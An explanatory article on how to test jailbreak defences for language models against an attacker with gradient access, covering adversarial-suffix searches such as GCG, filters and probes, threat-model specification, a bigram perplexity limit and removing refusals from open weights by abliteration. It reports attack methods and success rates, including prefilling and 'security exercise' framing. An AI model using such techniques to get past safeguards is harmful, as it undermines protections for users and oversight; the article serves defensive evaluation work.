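# Testing jailbreak defences against a single-turn attacker with gradient access

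## Jailbreaks, defences and gradients

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Defences against jailbreaks range from further training to filters that block suspicious text. Researchers test a defence by attacking it and counting how often they succeed, and the result depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to know and do. In one demanding test, the attacker has a copy of the model and can compute its gradients, which show how slight changes to the prompt would change the model's output. The attack itself must be a single prompt, with no conversation before it.

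### Tokens, loss and refusal

A large language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Write x for the prompt, y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of an answer, and θ for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A standard measure of how improbable an answer is under the model is the loss:

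L(θ, x, y) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

A language model trained only on raw text will continue almost any prompt, including a harmful request. Safety alignment is further training that makes it refuse such requests, usually using example answers written by people and comparisons between better and worse answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) examines which part of an answer this training affects. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, the aligned chat version of Llama-2-7B began its answer with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time. The unaligned version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but this fell to as low as 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with a refusal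 phrase. When they forced aligned models to begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

So refusal depends a good deal on the opening words. Those models were small and are now old, but *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety alignment as a known property of current models.

### What counts as a jailbreak

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, give a formal definition. A model M maps one token sequence to another. Let x be a harmful request that M ought to reject. The attacker turns x into a new input x' with the same intent. A judge J, in practice often another language model, takes an answer and a request and returns 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is not. The input x' is a jailbreak when

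J(M(x'), x) = 1.

The judge compares the answer with the original request x. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that the attacker may have changed the wording so much that nobody could match an answer to the original intent from the rewritten prompt x' alone. Their formula for the success rate nevertheless passes x' to the judge, so anyone repeating their measurements would have to decide which prompt they meant. When a defence is under test, M is the whole defended system, including the model, its system prompt, filters and any other safeguard. If a filter replaces the model's harmful answer with a refusal, the attack has failed.

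This definition depends on J, which is imperfect. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a perfect judge would solve the jailbreak problem. A developer could run it on every answer and withhold the harmful ones. The condition is also met in trivial cases. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an attacker who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which produces harmful output but teaches the attacker nothing.

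The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets an answer that the judge labels harmful. An attack that succeeds on 45 of 50 requests has an ASR of 90%. Qi and colleagues use the term only for runs with an attack, and call the same ratio without an attack the harmfulness rate. The distinction is useful because a model that already complies with a tenth of plain harmful requests would show an ASR of about 10% even if the attack had no effect.

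### The gradient in training and in attack

The gradient of a function lists the rate at which its output changes as each number it depends on increases slightly while the others stay fixed. To train a model, developers hold the text fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights θ, adjust each weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeat. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input x. Both gradients can be computed with the same algorithm, backpropagation.

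*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a simple case to show why the input gradient is so useful to an attacker. An image classifier multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weights have average magnitude m, and the attacker can change each input by at most ε. If the attacker changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though the size of each change stays the same. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so with ε at 8/255 of the full brightness range and m at 0.1, the total shifts by about 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift it by less than 0.2.

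For a real network the slopes vary from point to point, but the recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues is nearly the same:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here η is the change to the image, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss on the correct label. The attacker wants to raise this loss. One backward pass through the network gives all 3,072 components of this gradient. An attacker who sees only outputs would have to estimate them by changing the image and observing how the outputs change.

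With language models, attackers cannot use the judge's verdict on a finished answer as a loss, because the verdict does not vary smoothly with the prompt. They instead take a compliant opening as the target y and search for a prompt that lowers its loss. According to Qi and colleagues, this works because safety alignment is shallow, so a model that has begun to comply tends to continue.

The other complication is that text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers, but most points between embeddings correspond to no token. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, measured how much protection this gives by changing the embeddings directly. The chat version of Llama-2-7B then produced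 the compliant opening they wanted for every request in their benchmark, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. An attacker who must submit text can use the gradient only to rank possible token replacements, and then has to run the model to see which ones help. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the standard search for an adversarial suffix (tokens added after a harmful request to make the model comply), works this way. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random.

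### Families of defence

Surveys classify jailbreak defences differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts them by the stage at which they act, from training to the final check on the answer, while *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) sorts them by mechanism. Most defences that researchers test fall into five families.

**Safety prompts** need the fewest resources of these defences. The developer uses the system prompt, the text that the model receives before the user's message, to remind the model to refuse harmful requests. Some researchers optimise the wording with an algorithm. Boreiko and colleagues cite earlier work in which safe system prompts considerably reduced the success of basic attacks.

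**Training against attacks** changes the model itself. Developers collect or generate jailbreaks and train the model to refuse them, or they disturb its internal states during training and teach it to refuse anyway. Qi and colleagues tried a related method, training on answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals, so that refusal would depend less on the answer's first words. Developers do this work before release and it adds little computation to each query, but they have to repeat it for every new model.

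**Input and output filters** sit outside the model. An input filter may measure perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a language model. The gibberish produced by gradient searches tends to have high perplexity. Other filters are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe, such as the well-known Llama Guard, which can read the prompt and the answer together. Erase-and-check deletes parts of the prompt and runs a harm detector on what remains. Because a filter that blocked everything would reduce the ASR to zero, testers also need to measure the benign refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate requests that the defended system refuses or blocks.

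**Activation detectors** read the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. The simplest is a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers with a threshold. It adds very little computation because the model has already done most of the work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that was nearly as robust as separate classifier models. Combining the two improved robustness and reduced computation. Every system was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also put probes into production.

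**Random changes to the input** exploit the fragility of machine-made prompts. A few typos may break a suffix tuned token by token, but an ordinary request survives them. SmoothLLM, the best-known example, makes several copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each and takes the majority result. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls this method "perturb-and-vote" and classes it as an input-side defence. Xu and colleagues class it as an output filter, presumably because the vote comes after the model has answered.

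### Habits from image classifiers

Research on images produced the idea of attacking a network through its input gradient, and most of the rules for testing defences against such attacks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for pictures with invisibly small changes that make a classifier mislabel them. Other networks often mislabelled the same pictures, even when trained on different data. Goodfellow and colleagues then made the attack fast enough to use during training. In one kind of network, training on such examples reduced the error rate on attacked handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%.

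Researchers soon agreed on what the attacker could do. The altered image x' had to stay within a distance ε of the original, D(x, x') ≤ ε, and a common choice allowed each colour value to change by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Researchers also came to use white-box tests, in which the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients. These conventions let anyone check a published defence, and many failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which were claimed to be robust in the white-box setting. Seven appeared strong because of gradient masking, which made the gradients useless for finding harmful inputs but did not remove those inputs. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits stated in the original papers. Four of the seven ended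 with an accuracy of zero. Adversarial training, which did not mask its gradients, kept 47% accuracy on the standard image set CIFAR-10.

The image problem remains open. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that the strongest existing model correctly labels 93.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 74.1% of attacked ones, and that the paper's own addition raises accuracy on attacked images to 76.4%. The existing model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which puts human accuracy on attacked images at about 90% and estimates that matching it with current methods would take about 10³⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs), or thousands of years on a large cluster.

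Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2023 that language models were about to go through the same cycle of hopeful defences and faulty tests, and they seem to have been right. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored their attacks to twelve recent defences, some against jailbreaks and some against malicious instructions hidden in documents. The attacks broke most of the defences with an ASR above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

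### Why text has no natural bound

The limit on image changes exists because the correct label depends on the picture. Replacing a cat with a dog changes the correct label, so it doesn't count as fooling the classifier. A small ε roughly guarantees that the cat is still a cat, though the 2024 study of human accuracy found that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fitted their labels. Rando and colleagues observe that jailbreaks lack this dependence. Instructions for a weapon are unacceptable whatever prompt produced them, so x' need not resemble x. Text also has no obvious small step. Deleting the word "not" from a sentence can reverse its meaning, while adding a page of role-play around a request may leave its intent unchanged.

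Researchers can still impose limits, such as on the number of tokens the attacker adds, or on perplexity, as Boreiko and colleagues do. These limits are useful for comparing attacks, but researchers have to choose them, and a real attacker need not respect them.

Rando and colleagues doubt that language models are easier to defend than image classifiers. The argument for this view is that a classifier must go on recognising cats, while a language model only has to always avoid certain outputs. But an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes it unclear which outputs the model should avoid.

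### Kerckhoffs's principle

Whatever limits the testers choose, they must also decide whether the attacker knows how the defence works. The nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies this rule to machine learning and says that a test should assume the attacker knows the defence algorithm, even if the attacker cannot see the weights. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each query meet both conditions, so a test of SmoothLLM should assume the attacker knows that it alters characters in the prompt, but may assume the attacker doesn't know which ones.

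In tests by Nasr and colleagues, keeping the design of one defence secret helped it, but far less than it needed. The defence, MELON, was one of their twelve targets. It looks for malicious instructions in the material a model reads by running the model a second time on a dummy task, and it relies on the attacker not knowing that task. An automated search succeeded in 76% of cases with no knowledge of the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of its design.

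Companies rely on obscurity. Rando and colleagues grant that complex, partly secret systems have protected users from harmful content, but they object that outsiders cannot test such systems properly. Model weights are hard to classify under Kerckhoffs's rule because a company may keep them private for years, like a key, but cannot simply replace them after a leak.

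## Writing down what the attacker knows and may do

Before they start, testers have to fix several assumptions, including what the attacker knows about the defence. Security researchers call the full set a threat model. It covers the attacker's goals, knowledge, permitted actions and resource limits. Two teams that leave parts of it unstated can run the same attack on the same model and get different success rates without either making a mistake. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 272 studies in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* and concluded that a success rate belongs to a whole configuration of model, attack, defence, sample of requests and judge, so nobody can attribute it to the attack or the defence alone.

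The threat model for a single-turn attacker with gradient access needs to state the attacker's goal, access to the model and its filters, knowledge of the defence, permitted inputs, and search budget, as well as the number of answers sampled.

### The goal as a probability

As before, x is the harmful request, x' the attacker's prompt, M the defended system and J the judge. Let A be the set of prompts that the rules permit. The attacker's problem is then

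max over x' in A of Pr[ J(y, x) = 1 ], where y ~ M(x').

The last part means that y is one answer drawn from the system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) give almost the same objective in *SelfGrader*. Their guardrail scores each prompt and, if the score is above a threshold, returns a fixed safe message without running the model. They too judge only the answer that reaches the user.

The objective is a probability because the software usually picks tokens partly at random, to a degree set by the temperature. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt either works every time or never works. Boreiko and colleagues tested the random-search attack at temperature 0 and point out that this makes the attacker's task harder, because a harmful answer can't turn up by luck. At higher temperatures, an attacker can draw several answers and keep the worst. If one answer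 is harmful with probability p, an attacker who draws k answers succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A prompt that works 5% of the time with one draw works about 40% of the time with ten. For an attacker who submits one prompt and reads one answer, k is 1.

The attacker's goal can also be narrow or broad. Boreiko and colleagues let the GCG attacker search for a new prompt for each harmful request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a chosen fraction of the requests in a domain such as biology or explosives. A universal jailbreak is harder to find and more useful to the attacker, so a success rate for one goal is weak evidence about the other.

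### Three levels of access

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the architecture and weights, can observe internal states, and can compute the gradient of any internal or output value with respect to the inputs or the weights. With score access, the attacker can send any input and see the model's score for every possible next token, but can't see inside the model. With text-only access, the attacker sees only the generated answer.

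Researchers disagree about what to call an attacker who sees token probabilities but not the weights. Nasr and colleagues call this attacker black-box, while Hong and colleagues use grey-box. Zhang and colleagues include scores, along with gradients, among the internal states that define white-box access. An attack described only as "white-box" may therefore not have used gradients, so a specification should list what the attacker receives.

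In the current edition of its standard terminology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates what attackers know from what they can do. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of it. Grey-box covers everything between, including an attacker who knows a model and its parameters but not its training data. Under a strict reading, most published white-box attacks on language models are grey-box, because the developers of models such as Llama release the weights but not the training data. NIST also places adaptive attacks under white-box knowledge, because full knowledge of a system includes knowledge of its defences. Nasr and colleagues' three levels cover only the target model, so anyone using them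 in a test has to state separately what the attacker knows about the defence.

NIST's list of capabilities is also useful because its category of query access covers both how much the attacker controls generation, for instance by setting the temperature or making particular tokens more likely, and how much the model returns, for instance with or without log probabilities. The three levels cover only what the model returns, so two attackers with text-only access fall into the same level even if one can push the model towards chosen tokens and therefore has considerably more power.

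### Access to the filters

An attacker with access to a model may not have the same access to the filters around it. For example, a company can serve a model with public weights behind a private classifier. The attacker can then compute gradients for the model but may learn only that the classifier blocked a prompt. The specification therefore needs a separate line for each filter, stating which of the three levels of access the attacker has to it.

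*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) studies a detector that reads a prompt token by token while updating an internal state. The paper separates an attacker who can query only the detector's score from one who has the detector's weights and computes exact gradients to choose token replacements. Nasr and colleagues used an intermediate setting against four commercial and open detectors of malicious instructions. After each trial, their search received the detector's confidence score and whether it had raised a flag, which is more than an ordinary user would see. The search got past three of the detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

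An attacker may know much more about a filter than its weights. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examines a defence that looks for certain concepts in a model's internal states. Each concept corresponds to a direction in those states, and the detector checks the strength of the signal against a threshold. The attacker knows the directions, the thresholds and the examples used to calibrate them. For the paper's own replacement detector, the attacker also knows which layers and token positions it reads and the mean and spread of the values it treats as normal. The attacker may not change the model's weights or the calibration examples. The specification is more explicit than most, and makes clear that the defender could keep nothing secret.

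### Search trials and the submitted query

"One query" can mean one search trial, which is a prompt the attacker tests while looking for one that works, or one submitted query, which is the prompt the attacker then sends to the defended system. A single-turn test with one submission limits the number of submitted queries but not the number of search trials.

In its standard form, GCG takes 500 steps and evaluates 512 candidate prompts at each, as Nasr and colleagues note. That makes 256,000 trials to tune a 20-token suffix. An attacker who had to send these to a company's server at one per second would need about three days, and the company could slow the traffic or close the account. An attacker with the weights runs the trials on a private copy of the model. The company then sees only one message from a new user, so rate limits and bans can't interrupt the search.

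Trials on a copy of the target predict the submission's result only as well as the copy matches the target. With an exact copy of the whole system at temperature 0, the attacker should know the result before submitting, but small differences can change it. Boreiko and colleagues found that generating answers in batches with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, could considerably lower the success of attacks tuned token by token, because rounding errors changed the output. If the copy lacks a filter that the target has, the prompt is first tested against that filter when it is submitted. If the defence makes random changes, the attacker can test the prompt against other random draws, but not the one used for the submission.

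The term "single-turn" causes a related confusion because it describes the conversation and doesn't limit the number of attempts. In the PAIR attack, a second language model rewrites the harmful request. Boreiko and colleagues ran PAIR with 20 parallel streams of three steps each, which allows up to 60 single-message prompts per request. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, call an attacker multi-turn if it refines a query over several rounds.

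Researchers disagree about which trials should count towards the budget. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes comparing black-box attacks by calls to the target model, because every such attack has to make them, an outsider can count them, and providers restrict them in practice. Calls to the attacker's own helper models go into a separate column. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) applies the same rule to a related problem, in which someone trains a copy of a company's model on its answers. It counts only queries to the company and the number of distinct prompts. Local computation does not count, because the provider controls access to its service but not other people's computers.

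This rule makes sense when the attacker has no other way to learn about the target. For a white-box attacker, however, it leaves out the 256,000 GCG trials and counts the attack as one call. Boreiko and colleagues therefore count the attacker's total computation in FLOPs. *AI Security Leaderboard* uses dollars, calculated from the number of tokens and the provider's prices. Its figures depend on how sensibly the attacker spends, so it gives one estimate for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before confirming the promising ones, and another for an attacker who runs the full test on every candidate.

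Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit and assume a large amount of computation, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They accept that security can rest on computational difficulty, as it does in cryptography, but they don't think a defence counts as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can defeat it in 24 hours. This approach seems right for a final verdict on a defence but is less helpful for comparing two attacks, since an attack that needs a thousand times as much computation as another would look just as good. A specification can serve both purposes by giving trials and submissions on separate lines and reporting the computation used.

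### Rules that change the result if left unsaid

The specification should include the system prompt, because it affects the attack's success rate. Boreiko and colleagues gave every model the safety instructions written for Llama 2. With these instructions, Google's Gemma-7B often produced the opening the attacker wanted and then immediately refused. It did not do this without them. Removing the system prompt therefore changes the system being tested. The specification should also cover whether the attacker can read the system prompt, because an attacker running the search on a private copy of the model needs the exact text.

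A chat template is the fixed format in which the software wraps each message before the model reads it. It includes control tokens, which mark where the system prompt, the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. Attackers who can insert real control tokens can end their own message early and write text that appears to come from the developer or the model. Most services prevent this by converting whatever the user types into ordinary tokens, but attackers can still write ordinary text that looks like system-level instructions. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker mostly worked this way against defences based on further training.

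The threat model should state separately whether the attacker may write the start of the model's answer, known as prefilling, because refusal depends heavily on the opening words. Some services allow prefilling for legitimate reasons, such as setting the format of an answer. Boreiko and colleagues forbid it, as do Xu and colleagues, who want to measure jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour.

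The number of suffixes an attacker can choose from grows rapidly with the length allowed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in Llama 2, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens and about 10¹¹³ of 25 tokens. Boreiko and colleagues allowed 20 tokens for GCG and 25 for a random-search attack, PRS. PRS also places the request inside a long hand-written template, so the 25 tokens are only part of what the attacker adds. The rules should therefore state the total amount of text the attacker controls and whether any of it came from earlier jailbreaks. They should also require the attacker to submit text rather than tokens. The search works on tokens, and when software converts them to text and back, it may split the text differently, which can break a carefully optimized suffix.

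The term "white-box" does not establish whether the attacker may alter the weights. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) lets a white-box attacker modify any parameter, use the training data and fine-tune the model (train it further). Xu and colleagues give the white-box attacker full knowledge of the parameters but allow none of these. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers on image classifiers never had this problem. Anyone who can fine-tune a classifier can make it inaccurate, so nobody would count that as an attack. Fine-tuning away a language model's refusals is a real danger because it gets the attacker the harmful answer, but it does not test resistance to prompts. A jailbreak test should therefore send the submitted query to the original weights, even if the attacker altered private copies while preparing it.

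Finally, descriptions of the attacker often leave out thresholds and random seeds. A filter's threshold is a poor secret by the standard of Carlini and colleagues, because an attacker can often extract it by querying the system. If the attacker can calculate the filter's score for any prompt and see whether the system blocks it, each well-chosen query halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so ten queries narrow it about a thousandfold. It is safer to assume that the attacker knows the threshold. A seed can stay secret if the system draws a new one for each query, as in SmoothLLM. An attacker who knew the seed could tune a prompt to one particular set of random changes, and the defence would lose most of its purpose.

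### A worked example: the bigram limit

Boreiko and colleagues' threat model is unusually complete. The attacker sends one text message and gets one text reply. The attacker may not prefill the answer, remove the system prompt or change the chat template. They allow white-box access so that the test errs towards underestimating safety, although only one of their five attacks, GCG, needs it. The attacker's message must also look sufficiently like ordinary writing.

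They measure this with bigrams, or pairs of neighbouring tokens. From a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts, they counted how often each pair occurs. The estimated probability that token w follows token v is

P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v),

where C is the count. They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection gets a very small probability instead of zero. A window of eight tokens contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

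PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7),

the geometric mean of the seven inverse probabilities. Every run of eight consecutive tokens in the prompt must have a perplexity below 38,276. The rolling window prevents the attacker from hiding a short stretch of gibberish in a long, normal message.

In the invented string "the train to Leeds leaves at nine today", each word counts as one token. The middle column below gives made-up but plausible inverse probabilities. In the right-hand column, a nonsense token, "zqv", replaces "Leeds". In this imaginary collection, "to" occurs ten billion times but "zqv" never follows it, and "zqv" occurs a million times but "leaves" never follows it.

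| Pair | 1/P with "Leeds" | 1/P with "zqv" |
|---|---|---|
| the, train | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| train, to | 20 | 20 |
| to, Leeds / zqv | 5,000 | 10,000,000,000 |
| Leeds / zqv, leaves | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| leaves, at | 50 | 50 |
| at, nine | 100 | 100 |
| nine, today | 500 | 500 |
| Product | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Perplexity (seventh root) | about 338 | about 6,500 |

Both strings pass. The product of the seven factors can be as high as 1.2 × 10³², so a prompt can contain one or two unlikely words and still pass. The filter has to allow this because people mention rare names. If all eight tokens were nonsense and each pair had an inverse probability of ten million, the perplexity would be ten million and the filter would block the prompt. The suffixes that PRS found for Llama-2-7B without accounting for the filter had a similar bigram perplexity, about 12 million. After the researchers adapted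 the attack, the perplexity fell to 36,045, just inside the limit, and the attack still often worked.

Boreiko and colleagues chose the limit of 38,276 so that 99.9% of ten million windows of ordinary text, which they had not used for counting, would pass. This limit rejected all 95 GCG suffixes in their comparison set. They then checked it on 27,630 prompts from a public collection of instructions, and 99.9% of those passed too.

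The 99.9% figure applies only to short prompts, averaging about 30 tokens, from a collection meant to be in English. A 1,000-token prompt has 993 windows, so if one window in a thousand fails, a typical prompt of that length would contain about one failure and the filter would often reject it. When the researchers translated 300 requests into other languages, the filter rejected none in Chinese or Korean and only one of the English originals, but it rejected 29% in German and 69% in Finnish, so a provider with Finnish customers could not use it at this setting.

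Other researchers had measured perplexity with a language model, often the target itself. Boreiko and colleagues prefer counts because the limit then means the same thing for every target, and checking it takes only a table lookup. In a small comparison, their adapted attack succeeded equally often against both kinds of filter, but needed about 4.5 times as much computation against the filter based on the target's own perplexity. They suspect that some defences look strong only because attacking them is slow.

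### Whether a limit on text means anything

Rando and colleagues argue that no limit on a jailbreak attacker is meaningful, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt. They list ways published attacks escape any particular rule: role-play, gibberish suffixes, very long inputs, random alterations, and fine-tuning or pruning the model. A system that withstands every 20-token suffix may still produce a harmful answer to a paragraph of well-written fiction.

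The usual reply is that the limit on image changes was artificial too. Rando and colleagues themselves describe withstanding attacks within that limit as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness. The same applies to text. A system that fails against an attacker who may add only 20 tokens also fails against one who may add anything, so a failure under a stated limit is conclusive, while a success is provisional. A stated limit also lets a second team repeat the test or try another attack on the same terms, which is impossible when every paper lets its attacker do something different. However, there is no reason to choose one limit over another for text.

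A provider can enforce Boreiko and colleagues' limit by running their filter, which blocks any prompt that exceeds it. The limit is then part of the defended system and does not depend on the attacker's cooperation. Nobody enforces a 20-token suffix limit this way. However, Boreiko and colleagues do not control prompt length in their comparison, because two of the five attacks may add text of any length.

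A limit can also be too tight for the test to be informative. The first test of the state-space detector used gradients to shift the embeddings of 20 prompts by a total distance of at most 0.5 over the whole sequence. No prompt's score fell below zero, and the paper explains that the average score, about 3.7, was far too high for so small a change to matter. The result therefore mostly reflects the tight limit rather than the detector's robustness, which readers can recognise only because the paper states the limit.

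Rando and colleagues are less opposed to limits than their slogan suggests. They note that the field has mostly avoided toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks with a fixed-length prefix, but they recommend such formal, well-defined problems for research that aims at scientific understanding. They also ask researchers to say whether they are pursuing understanding or real-world security. The remaining disagreement is over whether passing a limited test shows that a system is safe to release. It doesn't, and a specification should not imply that it does.

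### A completed specification

The next page describes an invented test of an open-weight chat model with two filters. It borrows several settings from Boreiko and colleagues, including HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that comes with its own judge model.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defended system | Chat model with 8 billion parameters, exact version named; the developer's safety system prompt; bigram perplexity filter on the input; classifier on the output |
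| Goal | A harmful answer to each of 300 HarmBench requests, with a separate prompt for each |
| Judge | HarmBench's judge model, exact version named; it reads the original request and the answer that reaches the user |
| Access to the model | White-box: weights, internal states and gradients |
| Access to the filters | White-box for both, including thresholds |
| Knowledge of the defence | Complete; the attacker may redesign the search after studying it |
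| Secrets | None; the system makes no random choices |
| Altering weights | Allowed on private copies; the submitted query goes to the original model |
| System prompt and chat template | Fixed; the attacker can read both and change neither |
| Form of the attack | One user message in a new conversation, submitted as text |
| Control tokens | Not allowed; the software treats typed imitations as ordinary text |
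| Start of the answer | The attacker may not write any of it |
| Permitted text | The original request, unchanged, plus at most 20 tokens, counted after the software has converted the text back into tokens |
| Limit on perplexity | Below 38,276 in every window of eight tokens; the input filter enforces this |
| Starting material | The same neutral suffix for every request; no text from earlier jailbreaks |
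| Search trials | At most 256,000 per request, on a private copy of the whole system; FLOPs reported |
| Submitted queries | One per request, with no second attempt |
| Answers drawn | One, at temperature 0, of up to 512 tokens |
| Number format | 16-bit (float16) for both search and submission; one answer generated at a time |
| Legitimate use | Benign refusal rate on 1,000 ordinary requests, with the same thresholds as in the attack |
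| Outside the test | Longer conversations, images, prefilling, fine-tuning of the deployed model, break-ins to the provider's servers |

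## Choosing the access level for open and closed models

The invented test above gives the attacker the weights of the model and of both filters. In a real test, the defender has to decide whether an attacker could have them, which depends mainly on who holds them. Some developers publish their weights. Others keep them on their own servers and give customers access through an API, which lets other software send prompts to the model and receive answers. Many companies combine the two by downloading a public model, training it further on private data, adding filters and building a product on it.

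### Who holds the weights

For downloadable weights, the defender should assume white-box access, because anyone can compute the gradients. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight models, points out that developers can't recall weights after releasing them. The assumption therefore holds for as long as anyone uses the model. For a closed model, the defender should assume text-only access plus whatever else the API returns. For a product built on open weights, the attacker has gradients for the public base model but sees only the text the product returns.

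Products of this kind seem to be common in the United States, though good figures are scarce. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, written for the news site The Record, Smalley (2026) covers a congressional investigation of companies that build on Chinese models. Smalley names Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but gives no total count. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which led the investigation with a second committee, found that such models are already widely used but that much of this use is hard to track. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day.

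Keeping the base model's name secret gives little protection. Under Kerckhoffs's principle the defender should assume that the attacker knows it, and in Airbnb's case Congress has now published it. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that suppliers can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A company that buys such a product may not know that it is built on public weights, even if an attacker does. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would presumably list a product's components and so let the buyer work out which gradients an attacker can compute.

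How far those gradients help depends on how much the private training changed the model. Let θ be the public weights and Δ the change, so that the product runs on θ + Δ. For a prompt x' and a compliant opening y, the loss on the product is approximately

L(θ + Δ, x', y) ≈ L(θ, x', y) + Δ · ∇_θ L(θ, x', y).

The attacker can lower the first term but can't see the second. If the company trained the model lightly on customer-service conversations, the second term may be small, and a prompt found on the base model has a good chance of working on the product. If the company trained it specifically to resist jailbreaks, the second term may be large for exactly the prompts the attacker finds.

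The company's own testers have the product's weights, θ + Δ, so they can run the search twice, first with the base model's gradients and then with the product's. Suppose the attack succeeds on 20% of requests in the first run and 80% in the second. The company would then lose 60 percentage points of protection if its private weights leaked.

### Retraining as an alternative to prompting

Anyone who can compute gradients with respect to a prompt can also train the model to stop refusing. This makes open weights awkward for a jailbreak test, because a real attacker may find it easier to remove the refusals than to find a prompt that gets past them.

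In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, gives the result for each technique. Telling the model that it was taking part in a security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing the start of the model's reasoning, as though it had already decided to help, worked 92% of the time. Abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the refusal behaviour, worked every time.

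Abliteration took the researchers about 2,200 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and cost roughly $4,400. They estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports results on three public collections of harmful requests. The original model scored about 90% on all three, and the edited version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. The editing did not significantly reduce the model's other abilities.

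Those costs seem high compared with one gradient search but low compared with many. If finding one adversarial suffix cost $10 (an invented figure), $4,400 would pay for 440 suffixes, each tuned to one request. The edited model answers nearly any request without a search. Later attackers also pay nothing for the edit, since Vonk reports that modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of the release. They still have to pay to run the model, which needs data-centre hardware.

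The finding about GLM-5.3 doesn't depend on anything unusual about Zhipu's training, though it covers only one model, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that people can probably remove the guardrails of every open-weight model.

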